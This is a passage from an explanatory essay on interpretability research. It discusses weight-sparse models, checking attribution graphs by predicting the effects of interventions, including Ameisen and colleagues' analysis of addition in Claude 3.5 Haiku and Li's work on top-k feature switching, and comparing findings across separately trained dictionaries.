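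Weight-sparse models fall between built and ordinary networks. Researchers train them with nearly all the weights fixed at zero. If a neuron could receive 4,000 inputs but 99.9% of its weights are zero, researchers have only four inputs to examine. They don't know the circuit in advance, but they can trace a behaviour through the neurons themselves and then score a feature-learning tool against the circuit they find. The main doubt is whether an ordinary model, without this limit on its connections, would solve the same task in the same way.

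### Predicting interventions

Researchers can test an explanation of a model of any size by using the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention, then carrying out the intervention. The measured effect is the right answer against which they check the prediction. The test is fair only if the intervention wasn't used to build the explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues used interventions to check their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their graph had one set of paths for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The sum stayed in the nineties but ended in 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The two sets of paths were largely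 separate, as the graph showed, but the graph did not fully explain how the model calculated the last digit.

Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions of the exact effects were less accurate. One layer after an intervention, the predicted and real changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over later layers. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together and chose the layers where this had the largest effect, which makes those tests less demanding.

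Li identified one reason the graphs' predictions fail. The predictions rely on the same features staying active after an intervention, but a small change can alter which features score in the top $k$. In the two-neuron example with $k$ = 1, suppose an intervention lowers the first neuron's activity from 3 to 1. The score for chemistry falls from 5 to 3.8, while the score for dogs stays at 4. The encoder switches from chemistry to dogs, but the graph still predicts 3.8 for chemistry and zero for dogs.

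Such switches are common. In five pairs of public dictionaries, removing one feature changed the set of active features in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. For one pair, Li measured the error in the predicted change on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The median error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 when Li used the predicted scores to reselect the active features.

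But the improved graph was worse at predicting how the intervention would affect the model's choice of verb form. The switches between features implied a larger change in the activations than had occurred. In the example, the reconstruction goes from (3, 4) to (0, 4), so the first neuron appears to fall by 3 when it fell by only 2. An explanation can therefore predict a dictionary's features well but the model's behaviour poorly, so researchers have to specify which of the two a test scores.

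Prediction tests can be run directly on large models, which is their main advantage over compiled networks. But they cover only the interventions someone has tried, and two different explanations may predict the same results.

### Agreement between dictionaries

Researchers can also train several dictionaries on one model and see which findings recur. This doesn't require knowing the true wiring, and it works for models of any size. It measures how much a finding depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights or the number of features.

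Dictionaries can disagree about a feature they both contain, because one encoder keeps it and the other drops it. Li transferred attribution graphs between dictionaries from different training runs and found that much of a graph was lost if each dictionary kept only its own active features. The lost part belonged to features that the second dictionary contained but whose scores fell just below its encoder's cutoff.

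Comparing groups of features may be more reliable than comparing single features, because one dictionary might have a single feature for days of the week while another has one for each day. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that if each concept corresponds to a block of features, rearranging the information within the blocks does not change the effect of setting a block to a given state. In a small synthetic experiment, they transferred interventions between separately trained autoencoders and got approximately the intended effects. Their proof assumes that researchers already know which features belong to which concept, and for a language model they would have to work that out first.

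Agreement between dictionaries is also weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because dictionaries trained the same way can share the same faults. If the training rule favours features that combine concepts, every dictionary may contain a feature for blue squares, even if the model only represents blue and square separately.
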